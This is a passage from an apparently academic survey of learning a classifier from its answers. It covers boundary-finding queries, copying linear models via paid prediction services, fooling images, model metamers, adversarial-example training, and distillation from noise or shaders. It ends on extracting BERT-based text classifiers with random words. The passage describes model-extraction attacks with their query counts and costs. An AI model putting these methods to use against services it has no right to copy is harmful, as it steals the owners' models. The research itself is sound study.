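Synthesised queries don't help with every kind of boundary. Wang and Dughmi's counterexample is an interval on a line. Suppose there are 1,000 evenly spaced points and the classifier labels inputs "yes" only inside a very short interval around one of them. Every query outside the interval returns "no", which rules out only one position, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Querying between the points doesn't speed this up. The difficulty is in finding the interval, since a learner given one point inside it can find both ends with two binary searches.

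A line has the same slope and intercept everywhere, so measuring it in one place gives information about the rest of it. But the position of an interval has no effect on labels far away. A distant label helps only if the same parameters determine the boundary both there and near the natural data.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a toy case that has the same line and data region as the example above. The boundary is $y = \alpha x$ with $\alpha = 1$, and natural data have $x$ between 20 and 80. If the line is straight throughout, $\alpha$ is the only unknown, and by the paper's count two data points are enough to find it. The paper then replaces the boundary on each side of the data region with a different line. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so there are now five unknowns, and the learner needs at least six points. With two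 new lines on each side, there are nine unknowns and the learner needs ten points. (These counts suit points known to lie exactly on the boundary. With hard labels, finding each such point would take a bisection.) The classifier labels natural data the same way in all three cases.

A learner that assumes the boundary is straight can be badly wrong here. Suppose the boundary is $y = 40 - x$ to the left of the data region and $y = 160 - x$ to the right. The searches at $x = 0$ and $x = 100$ find crossings at 40 and 60, and the learner joins them with the line $y = 40 + 0.2x$. At $x = 20$ and $x = 80$ this line is wrong by 24. A check at $x = 50$ wouldn't reveal the error, because the false line and the true boundary both have a height of 50 there. More bisections would locate the two crossings more precisely but wouldn't correct the line between them. The learner could find the bends by searching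 at many values of $x$, but it would have to cover the whole range, because it doesn't know where the natural data are. Shafran and colleagues argue that large models behave somewhat like this, with boundaries in different regions largely independent of each other, and they test the idea on trained classifiers.

Shared parameters are not always enough, either. Wang and Dughmi construct a boundary that is flat except for one triangular bump, which can be in any of $k$ places. The height of the flat part has $k \cdot 2^k$ possible values, and each value corresponds to one place, so measuring the height anywhere along the flat part would reveal where the bump is. But there are too many values for this to save queries. With $k = 20$, there are about 21 million values, and a binary search takes 25 queries, while checking the places one at a time takes at most 19. Wang and Dughmi prove that, for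 $k$ of 8 or more, a learner that makes at most $k/4$ queries finds the right place less than half the time, even if it combines the two methods.

Even for a single straight boundary, very distant queries work only if the classifier follows the same rule far from the data. Suppose the data are Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the boundary is three standard deviations from the centre. Only 0.13% of natural examples lie beyond it, so a learner has to label about 740 of them to find one. If the learner instead queries points 1,000 standard deviations from the centre, nearly half of all directions lead to the rare side, because the boundary is so close to the centre by comparison. Two or three queries will probably find that side. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that this method is fragile, because natural examples practically never occur that far out and a classifier could give arbitrary answers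 there with almost no effect on its accuracy. They show that once a tiny amount of such noise is possible, the learner again needs close to $1/p$ queries to find its first rare example, where $p$ is the fraction of natural examples on the rare side.

### What it costs to copy a linear model

A linear classifier meets the condition completely, because one set of weights determines every label. If it also returns probabilities, copying it is a matter of solving equations. Logistic regression, a standard linear model, computes the probability $p$ of "yes" from

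$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_0 + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d.$$

Each answer gives one equation in the $d + 1$ unknown weights, so $d + 1$ suitably varied inputs are enough to find them. The inputs can otherwise be any numbers.

Some services also report the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, which a rejected loan applicant, for example, might want to know. Otto and colleagues show that a single such answer can reveal the entire linear model. If the service measures change as straight-line distance, the altered input lies on the boundary and the direction of the change is perpendicular to the boundary, which is enough to determine the hyperplane. If the service instead adds up the changes in each feature, the smallest change may alter just one feature, and the learner needs up to $d + 1$ answers.

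Hard labels are also enough to locate the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treated a paid prediction service as the oracle. Their learner kept track of all the weights consistent with the labels so far, and synthesised queries that would quickly shrink this set. For a classifier of digit images with 64 input values, it took 900 queries to find the direction of the boundary to within 0.0001, or less than a hundredth of a degree. At Amazon's price of \$0.0001 per query, this cost nine cents. The learner used about 14 queries per weight, roughly as many as a binary search needs to reach a precision of one part in 10,000.

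This method fails if some labels are wrong, because a single error can permanently rule out the true weights. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) avoids this by never ruling anything out completely. The learner starts with two of the $d$ input directions and searches for the boundary's orientation within that plane. It assigns a probability to every possible orientation, and each query splits the total probability in half. If the oracle gives a wrong answer with probability $\rho$, the learner multiplies the probabilities of orientations that agree with the answer by $2(1-\rho)$ and the rest by $2\rho$. With $\rho = 0.4$ these factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so a wrong answer changes the probabilities only modestly and later answers can correct it. With $\rho = 0$ the procedure is ordinary binary search. The direction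 found in each search replaces the two it started with, so after $d - 1$ searches one direction remains, which is the estimate of the boundary's orientation.

The total number of queries grows in proportion to $d$. For a noise-free linear classifier of 28 by 28 images, Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires about 16,400 queries for an error of 0.01, which would cost \$1.64 at Amazon's price. In experiments with 1,000 dimensions, they compared the method with repeating each query several times and taking the majority answer. For the same number of queries, the method's error was about ten times smaller when noise was very low and about 1,000 times smaller when 20% of the answers were wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the method on the 64-input digit classifier while flipping 40% of the labels at random, and it needed 36,546 queries, or \$3.65.

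These searches concentrate their queries near the boundary, and a service can take advantage of that by using slightly different weights for each answer. Labels near the boundary then become little better than coin tosses, and both search methods failed in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests. They got around this by giving up the search. They queried random points $x_i$ on a sphere, wrote each label $y_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and added up the results:

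$$w \;\propto\; \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

The same averaging that produced a letter S from people's answers about noise here produces $w$, an estimate of the boundary's orientation. Averaging is much less efficient than a search. Reaching an error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million, which would cost \$1,000.

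## Is a model's answer on an unrecognisable input a fact about the world or about the model?

A sceptic would say that labels on static are worthless because static has no true class. On this view, if a classifier labels static "7", that label is no more correct than "2", and a second model trained on such labels would learn nothing from them.

The label is arbitrary as a description of the picture, but the classifier computes it from the same weights that it applies to handwriting, and gets the same result every time. If $f$ is the function that the classifier computes and $x$ is the static, then $f(x) = 7$ is an exact fact about $f$. If someone else labelled the same static by rolling a ten-sided die, a person would find both lists of labels equally senseless, but only the classifier's list would come from something that can read digits.

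A better argument for the sceptic is that training corrects a classifier's answers only on the training examples, so its answers far from them may be accidents of one training run. In that case, $f(x) = 7$ would be true but would only help predict how $f$ labels other static. One way to check is to give the same image to separately trained networks. If they return the same label much more often than chance, the label probably reflects something in the training data or in how such networks learn from it. Otherwise, it is probably peculiar to one network.

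### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that a network would label with near-certainty. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. The algorithm kept the best image so far for each class. At each step it made a randomly altered copy of one of these images, and the copy replaced the best image of any class for which it scored higher. The algorithm needed only the network's output probabilities. In one version it changed pixels independently, starting from noise, and the results looked like static. In another it evolved a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

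Fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce unrecognisable images that an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.94% classified as each of the digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network with 1,000 classes trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations. The static-like images reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although they passed 99% for 45 classes.

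Nguyen and colleagues' explanation favours the sceptic. They attribute the high confidence to the images' distance from the decision boundary, since the region that a classifier assigns to "lion" can extend far beyond photographs of lions. Their retraining experiment points the same way. They added 9,000 fooling images to AlexNet's training set as a 1,001st class and trained a new network. Its error rate on photographs was similar to the old one's, but the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88% to 12%. So two networks can be about equally good at classifying photographs and still give very different answers on unrecognisable patterns. (On MNIST, 15 rounds of this retraining didn't help.)

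Other networks often agreed with the labels, however. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the patterned images to a second ImageNet network, identical except for its random starting weights, it returned the same top label for 64% of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreement was about 17% to 21%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Many of the patterns also contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People can sometimes notice such clues too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to images made to mislead it, and did better than chance on most of the images.

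Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, started from a black image, changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and kept the change if it raised the probability of the target class. After 50,000 tries per class, the search had changed less than 4% of the image, and the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet-50 and over 99% for ViT-B/16, a more recent transformer network. Gupta and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of each network, with an extra class for fooling images. With three times as many tries, the search again reached medians of at least 97% on all three. Nguyen and colleagues saw more benefit from retraining on ImageNet, and the difference may be because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer.

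A follow-up found almost no agreement between models. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to CLIP, a model trained to convert images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when an image and caption belong together. The search started from a white image and changed about 0.3% of the colour values, producing scattered dots. CLIP picked the intended caption for these dots from 1,000 options 94% of the time. DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, ranked the intended class first for 0.6% of the same images, and a second CLIP model, which cuts images into larger patches, matched 1.1%. So the match between the dots and "Irish water spaniel" is almost entirely a fact about one model, whereas a patterned "starfish" also reflects something that other networks learned from photographs of starfish.

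### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

Fooling images match a photograph only in the final label. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that also match it inside the network. They recorded a photograph's activations, the numbers the network computes at some intermediate stage, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Later stages work only from this stage's output, so their activations and the final label match too. Feather and colleagues call such an image a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people.

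Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, chairs and trucks. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than chance would allow and the network gave both the same label. Online participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. People identified natural photographs correctly about 89% of the time in an earlier laboratory version, and did at least as well online. Metamers from a network's early stages closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. People did little better than chance, one in 16, on metamers from the last stages. This was true of all ten standard image networks the team tested, and the results were much the same with speech, where listeners had to identify one word out of 793.

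A metamer is hard for the sceptic to dismiss because, from the matched stage onwards, the network does nearly the same calculation for the noise as for the photograph of a bear. If its label for the photograph is evidence about how it identifies bears, so is its label for the noise.

A network's label for an unrecognisable input may tell us only about that network. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard network. Across many models and stages, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also those that other networks got wrong. So if people can't recognise a metamer, that is some evidence that its label is peculiar to the network it was made from.

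Feather and colleagues considered whether people might also have peculiarities of this kind. Nobody can check directly, because making a person's metamers would require access to all the relevant activity in their brain. But such peculiarities don't seem inevitable. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly, made the network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. They were still harder to recognise than photographs.

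Later work has extended the method to other kinds of network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers from several networks at once. When the networks were transformers trained to resist small alterations, the metamers looked natural but scored low on recognisability. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks whose inputs are sets of linked points.

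### Training on labels that look wrong

None of this shows whether a label that makes no sense to people can teach another network anything about the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this with recognisable photographs whose labels all look wrong to people. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

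1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a deer.
3. Alter the pixels very slightly until the classifier gives the photograph its new class. Such an image is called an *adversarial example*.
4. Store the altered photograph with the new class as its label. A person sees a cat labelled "deer".
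5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The new networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
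| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The 43.7% is the more surprising of the two results from altered images, because a network that learned what people see in those images would label every test cat "deer" and get almost everything wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this in terms of features. A feature $g$ is any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

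$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot g(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is also robust if this remains true after the worst alteration $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

Some features are useful but not robust. They might be faint textures that distinguish deer from cats in photographs, but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. The altered cat still has a cat's visible shape, but its faint textures are now a deer's. The new network learned to associate those textures with "deer", and real deer have them too. On this account, the label "deer" accurately described a part of the image that people don't notice.

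Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the alterations also contained fainter versions of robust features. A linear model that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the images with random new classes, so those features explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, so robust features don't explain the 43.7%.

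### Does the knowledge come from the images or from the first network?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, and it got 63.1% of the test photographs right. The network then labelled all 50,000 training photographs, and Wallace threw away the ones it got right. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these got 49.7% of the test photographs right.

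Wallace argues that the labels leak the first network's knowledge, which makes both experiments unusual forms of distillation. The images can even come from a different task. Wallace also had an MNIST classifier label pictures of clothing as digits, and a student network trained on those labels could classify real digits.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggest how one network's mistakes could pass on knowledge to another. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network that learns this association from the wrong label will still get many real frogs right.

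The two readings make different predictions. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the alterations work by changing useful features, then images altered in some other way should teach a student nothing about real photographs. Such images should also fail to mislead other networks, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same useful features. If the labels instead leak the first network's knowledge, then any large set of images with that network's labels should teach a student to behave like it, regardless of what the alterations change.

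Nakkiran (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by altering CIFAR-10 photographs so that one network would give each of them the next class in the list, while ten other networks would still give the original class. The alterations worked on the first network 98.6% of the time but misled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the usual way. Nakkiran then trained one student on each set, with the photographs labelled as the next class. On ordinary test photographs, the student trained on the usual alterations gave the correct class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4% of the time. For the student trained on Nakkiran's alterations, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. That student had learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have from the same images.

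This counts against the simplest version of Wallace's reading. The first network's predictions matched nearly all the labels in both sets, but the student trained on Nakkiran's images behaved nothing like it on ordinary photographs. However, the test is somewhat biased because Nakkiran's method also makes each photograph a clearer example of its original class for the ten other networks, which makes the student more likely to learn the shifted labels.

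In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples like Nakkiran's exist. They also argue that a weaker version of Wallace's reading is the same as their own. The student networks learned even when their architecture differed from the first network's, so they must have picked up its features rather than copied its weights, and this helped on real photographs only because the features were good. This seems right, and it leaves little disagreement, since Wallace explains where the students' knowledge came from and Ilyas and colleagues explain why it was useful. The first network had learned those features from correctly labelled photographs.

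A network's labels can also reveal things it has learned that are not true of the world. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could do this task even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But the network had also fitted the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. Those reversed answers reflect errors in the training labels rather than any real difference between black and white images.

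Researchers still disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that depend on the data from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are vulnerable partly because they store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. In small models, changing the amount of overlap changed how easily an attacker could mislead them. In full-sized networks, the paper showed only the reverse, that making a network more robust changed the overlap, so its results don't establish how much of their vulnerability the overlap explains.

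### What a label can support

A label on an unrecognisable input always shows how the labeller answers that input. If a service alters its model's answers before returning them, the label shows how the service answers. Whether the label also helps to predict the labeller's answers on natural inputs depends on how the input was made and on the student model's assumptions, as Nakkiran's images show.

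A claim about the world needs something more. Let $c(x)$ be the true class of a natural input, $f(x)$ the teacher's label and $s(x)$ the student's. Whenever the student agrees with the teacher and the teacher is right, the student is right too, so

$$\Pr[s(x) \neq c(x)] \;\le\; \Pr[s(x) \neq f(x)] + \Pr[f(x) \neq c(x)],$$

where all three probabilities are for natural inputs. If a teacher reads 98% of handwritten digits correctly and its student agrees with it on 97% of them, the student must be right on at least 95%.

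Labels on static can reduce the first term on the right by helping the student match its teacher on real digits, but they can't show how large the second term is. If the teacher classifies every barred 7 as a 4, a perfect copy will too. More labels on static wouldn't expose the mistake, because static has no true class to compare them with. To find it, someone who knows which digits the writers meant would have to check the teacher's labels on real barred 7s.

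## Which unrecognisable inputs teach a student the task, and which do not?

A student trained only on a teacher's labels for meaningless images can be almost as accurate as the teacher on real photographs, or no better than guessing. The result depends on the transfer set and on how the student trains on it.

### Matching a function on a transfer set

Distillation treats the teacher as a function to copy. For each input $x$ in the transfer set $D$, both networks compute a list of class probabilities, $p^T(x)$ for the teacher and $p^S(x)$ for the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the total difference between the lists as small as possible:

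$$\min_{\text{student}} \; \sum_{x \in D} \sum_i p^T_i(x)\,\ln\frac{p^T_i(x)}{p^S_i(x)}$$

The inner sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two lists are identical. With natural data, researchers often add a term that rewards the student for predicting the true class. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) omits this term because its inputs have nothing to do with the teacher's classes. Without the term, natural images affect the student only if $D$ contains some.

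Most experiments also soften the labels by dividing the scores by a *temperature* $\tau$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

In the earlier example, where the top score leads each of the other nine by 5, the top class's share falls from 94% at $\tau = 1$ to 58% at $\tau = 2$ and 12% at $\tau = 20$. At a high temperature, the student has to match the teacher's ranking of the other classes as well as its top class.

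### Shaders, random shapes and noise

Frank and Davis (2024) make the most direct comparison of meaningless transfer sets in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* They used three kinds of image. The most elaborate came from 1,089 shaders, which are small graphics programs that draw abstract patterns. The second kind consisted of overlapping circles, squares and triangles in flat random colours. The third was noise, with each pixel's colour drawn at random using the average and spread of the colours in the teacher's training photographs.

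1. Train a teacher, a ResNet-50 network, on real photographs.
2. Have the teacher label a large number of the meaningless images. Keep 50,000, with the same number from every class that the teacher predicts, repeating images where a class has too few.
3. Each time an image comes up in training, alter it at random. The alterations include warping the image, inverting its colours and blending it with another image.
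4. Train a smaller ResNet-18 student, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's soft labels over 400 passes through the images.
5. Test the student on real photographs.

The table gives percentage accuracy on real test photographs. The "original photographs" column is for students whose transfer set was the teacher's own training images.

| Teacher's task | Classes | Teacher | Original photographs | Shaders | Random shapes | Noise |
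|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 10 | 95.48 | 95.98 | 94.02 | 92.08 | 69.24 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 97.80 | 98.60 | 98.45 | 98.05 | 54.55 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 91.39 | 86.80 | 72.59 | 42.19 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.45 | 78.35 | 73.27 | 66.02 | 22.09 |
| Aircraft types | 100 | 91.27 | 89.62 | 69.21 | 40.71 | 1.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 65.66 | 67.14 | 56.89 | 28.03 | 5.37 |

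On both ten-class tasks, the shader students came within 1.5 points of their teachers or beat them, without training on any photographs. Even the students trained on noise scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. But the noise student learned nothing useful about aircraft types, where guessing gives 1%. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference. CIFAR-100 and the aircraft collection both have 100, yet the shader student kept 95% of its teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and only 76% on aircraft. Telling one airliner from another depends on finer details than telling a lorry from a frog.

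Frank and Davis suggest that random shapes work better than noise because they contain lines and corners, and that shaders work better still because they add texture and variety. This fits the earlier point that a label on an input far from the natural data helps only if the same parameters also determine labels near that data. An image network applies the same edge and texture detectors to every input, so a student that must match its teacher on shaders probably needs detectors that also work on photographs. Noise has few edges or textures to detect. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment measured only accuracy.

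Longer training closes part of the remaining gap. With a stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, a vision transformer that scored 98.54%, the student trained on shader images reached only 83.30%. Training it for three times as long added more than 7 points.

### Why photographs of aircraft taught less than noise

Real photographs can make a much worse transfer set than noise. When Frank and Davis used the aircraft photographs to distil the CIFAR-10 teacher, the student's accuracy was 11.39%, barely above guessing, compared with 69.24% using noise. The cat and dog photographs gave 30.85%.

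The difference lies in how the teacher labels the images. Frank and Davis measured how evenly its labels were spread over the classes, on a scale from 0 (every image got the same label) to 1 (all classes were equally common). The aircraft photographs scored 0.12, equivalent to an even spread over 1.3 of the ten classes. The shaders scored 0.94, equivalent to 8.7 classes. CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes, so the teacher presumably gave nearly all the aircraft photographs that label, and the student learned little about frogs or lorries. The comparison somewhat favours the synthetic images, because the experiment balanced them by predicted class but used the aircraft photographs as they were.

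A further test shows that the photographs' subject hadn't prevented the student from learning. Frank and Davis slightly altered the pixels of the aircraft photographs so that the images crossed the teacher's decision boundaries. They kept pairs of images from just before and just after each crossing, along with copies pushed deeper into each class. A person would still have seen aircraft, but the teacher's labels now included the other classes. Adding these images raised the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy from 11.39% to 88.14%.

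Blending, which mixes two images from the transfer set in random proportions, mattered even more for the shader images. People struggled to label Baum and Lang's blends of digits, but a teacher can label any blend. Without blending or any other alterations, the shader student reached only 31.84% on CIFAR-10. Blending alone raised this to 92.20%, and the other alterations without blending raised it to as much as 93.37%. A student trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs reached 87.33% without any alterations, so variety matters much more when the images are unnatural. With alterations, the teacher labels up to 20 million different inputs over 400 passes, so it contributes more than the figure of 50,000 images suggests.

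Soft labels helped only a little. When the teacher gave only the name of the top class instead of soft labels, the shader student's accuracy fell from 94.02% to 91.68%, while the accuracy of a student trained on real photographs did not fall.

Frank and Davis draw four criteria from these results:

- The teacher's answers should be spread evenly over all its classes.
- The images that it assigns to each class should cover as much of that class's region as possible.
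- The images should be varied and complex, which makes them useful for more tasks and reduces the number needed.
- The labels should carry information about the boundaries, either because they are soft or because some of the images lie near a boundary.

The evidence for spreading inputs evenly across classes is weaker than the evidence for covering every class. With 20,000 shader images and no blending, an even spread gave 90.34% and a very uneven one 88.93%. Most of these follow-up tests also used a single pair of networks on CIFAR-10.

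### What balancing the classes achieves

Nayak and colleagues had already tested class balance on plain noise. Their method accepts an image only if the class the teacher assigns it to isn't yet full. They trained students on this balanced noise and on unselected noise, each with and without alterations such as scaling, rotation and flipping. The figures are again percentage accuracy on real test images.

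| Teacher's task | Teacher | Unselected noise | Balanced noise | Unselected, with alterations | Balanced, with alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34 | 81.62 | 92.88 | 89.01 | 95.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.84 | 33.49 | 70.15 | 38.37 | 74.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03 | 14.38 | 31.30 | 47.50 | 67.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.05 | 2.09 | 5.40 | 3.30 | 18.20 |

Balancing the classes made most of the difference on clothing images, but alterations mattered more on CIFAR-10. Nayak and colleagues think that alterations help mainly by adding variety to the classes with few examples. Alterations may also help because enlarging or rotating noise blends neighbouring pixels, which gives it some of the structure that plain noise lacks.

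They also used 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs to test what happens when classes are missing. With photographs from only two classes, the student's accuracy was 19.56%. This rose to 34.50% with four classes, 46.08% with six, 58.94% with eight and 71.24% with all ten. A student that only answered with two of the ten classes could get at most 20%, so the soft labels on those photographs taught it almost nothing about the other eight.

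However, a student can sometimes learn classes that are missing from its transfer set. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a classifier of house-number digits using photographs of only five of the ten digits, and the student still got 96.1% on all ten, compared with the teacher's 96.2%. The soft labels must have carried enough information about the missing digits. It isn't clear why this worked for house numbers but not for CIFAR-10, though the digit task is easier and the transfer set may have been up to five times larger.

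### Why noise works in some experiments and fails in others

Truong and colleagues also report a failure in the same work. They allowed at most 50,000 different images from any other dataset, used soft labels, and tried several temperatures and training schedules. They also tested purely random inputs. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Transfer set | CIFAR-10 teacher (95.5) | House-number teacher (96.2) |
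|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | not tested |
| House numbers | 66.6 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | 37.2 | 89.5 |
| Random inputs | 10.0 | 84.1 |

The house-number student learned most of its task from random inputs, but the CIFAR-10 student learned nothing from them. Truong and colleagues conclude that similarity to the teacher's training data is critical for complex tasks. They suggest that recognising digits requires simpler internal features, which a student can learn even from noise.

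Task difficulty matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Frank and Davis got 69.24% on CIFAR-10 with noise. Like Truong and colleagues, they used a ResNet-18 student, but they balanced the classes, altered the images heavily and trained for four times as many passes. Nayak and colleagues found a similar range within one set of experiments, from 14.38% for plain noise to 67.40% for balanced and altered noise. So the 10.0% probably reflects how Truong and colleagues used the noise as well as the difficulty of CIFAR-10.

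*The Knowledge Within* (2019) describes one reason why noise can fail. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages collected during training. Training on noise changes these averages, which makes them wrong for photographs. But ResNets normally have such layers, and ResNet students learned from noise in other tests, so this can't be the only reason for the failure.

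The kind of noise matters too. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, copied an MNIST classifier using 600,000 images whose pixels were independently black or white. The student classified 95.93% of real digits correctly, compared with 99.03% for its teacher. Conditions were favourable, because they had soft labels, knew the teacher's architecture, and gave images from rare classes extra weight in training. The teacher labelled only 198 of the 600,000 images "6". A clothing classifier labelled only 12 images "sneaker", and its student reached 75.31% accuracy, compared with 92.16% for the teacher.

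In shorter runs with 60,000 images each, Roberts and colleagues compared five kinds of noise on MNIST. Uniform noise gave 11.72%, Gaussian noise 68.79% and black-or-white pixels 76.58%. The best result, 98.02%, came from the Ising model, a formula from physics that makes each pixel tend to match its neighbours and so produces blotches. Blotchy noise therefore did better than ten times as many images of independent pixels. (Nayak and colleagues got 81.62% on MNIST with uniform noise and a different network, so the ranking may not hold in general.)

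The fourth teacher classified letters in many typefaces with 88.62% accuracy. It spread its labels for noise more evenly than the other three teachers did, with at least 3,950 images in every class, but the student reached only 10.47% accuracy. A transfer set can therefore cover every class without teaching the student the task.

A recent test suggests that using more noise images can't make up for their lack of structure. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, distilled four vision transformers into one student that copied their internal features. With Gaussian noise, the student's ImageNet accuracy was 21.1% after training on 1,000 images and 22.6% with a million. Random shapes gave 64.7% and 66.9%. Yavuz and colleagues then adjusted the pixels of the shapes to make the teachers' features differ as much as possible, both between parts of each image and between images. This gave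 74.1% with 1,000 images, slightly more than the 72.6% from 1,000 photographs. With a million images, the adjusted shapes reached 78.2% and photographs 83.2%. All the transfer sets look better here than they would in Frank and Davis's test, because Yavuz and colleagues used labelled photographs to fit a final layer to the student's features.

### The trial in which students learned nothing from noise

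In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues report that students could not learn from queries chosen with Gaussian noise. They suggest that this is because noise doesn't represent the input distribution. They don't give the accuracy, the number of queries or details of the teacher, so any explanation of why later attempts succeeded where this one failed is partly guesswork.

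Noise can't have failed only because it is unrepresentative, since abstract shaders don't represent photographs either. Task difficulty is also an unlikely reason if the trial used MNIST, as the main attack did, because later students learned MNIST from noise. The label type and the number of queries seem more important. The attack used only hard labels, and its main MNIST version trained on about 6,400 inputs. If the noise trial was similar and the teacher's labels were as uneven as those Roberts and colleagues found, only about two of the 6,400 noise images would have been labelled "6".

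Hard labels make uneven coverage much worse. If 99% of noise images get the same label, each hard label carries on average only 0.08 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits when ten classes are equally common. At that rate, 6,400 hard labels carry about as much information as 160 balanced ones. Soft labels avoid this problem because the probabilities of the other nine classes vary from image to image even when the top class doesn't. A student can still learn from hard labels alone, as the shader student with 91.68% shows, but that student had balanced classes and many more labelled inputs.

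The most likely explanation is therefore that Papernot and colleagues had too few labels, that each label gave only the top class, and that most labels named the same few classes. This is an inference, and confirming it would require repeating their trial while changing one condition at a time. Attackers can also avoid the problem by training a generator to produce more informative queries, as the next section describes.

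### Random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied several text classifiers with random sequences of words. Text seems a harder case because classifying a sentence depends on what its words mean, and random sequences contain little information about that. Each teacher was a version of BERT, a publicly released language model trained on a large body of ordinary text, that had been trained further on one task. The student started from the public BERT and was trained on the teacher's answers to the random sequences. For comparison, other students were trained on answers to queries built from Wikipedia text.

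| Task | Queries | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

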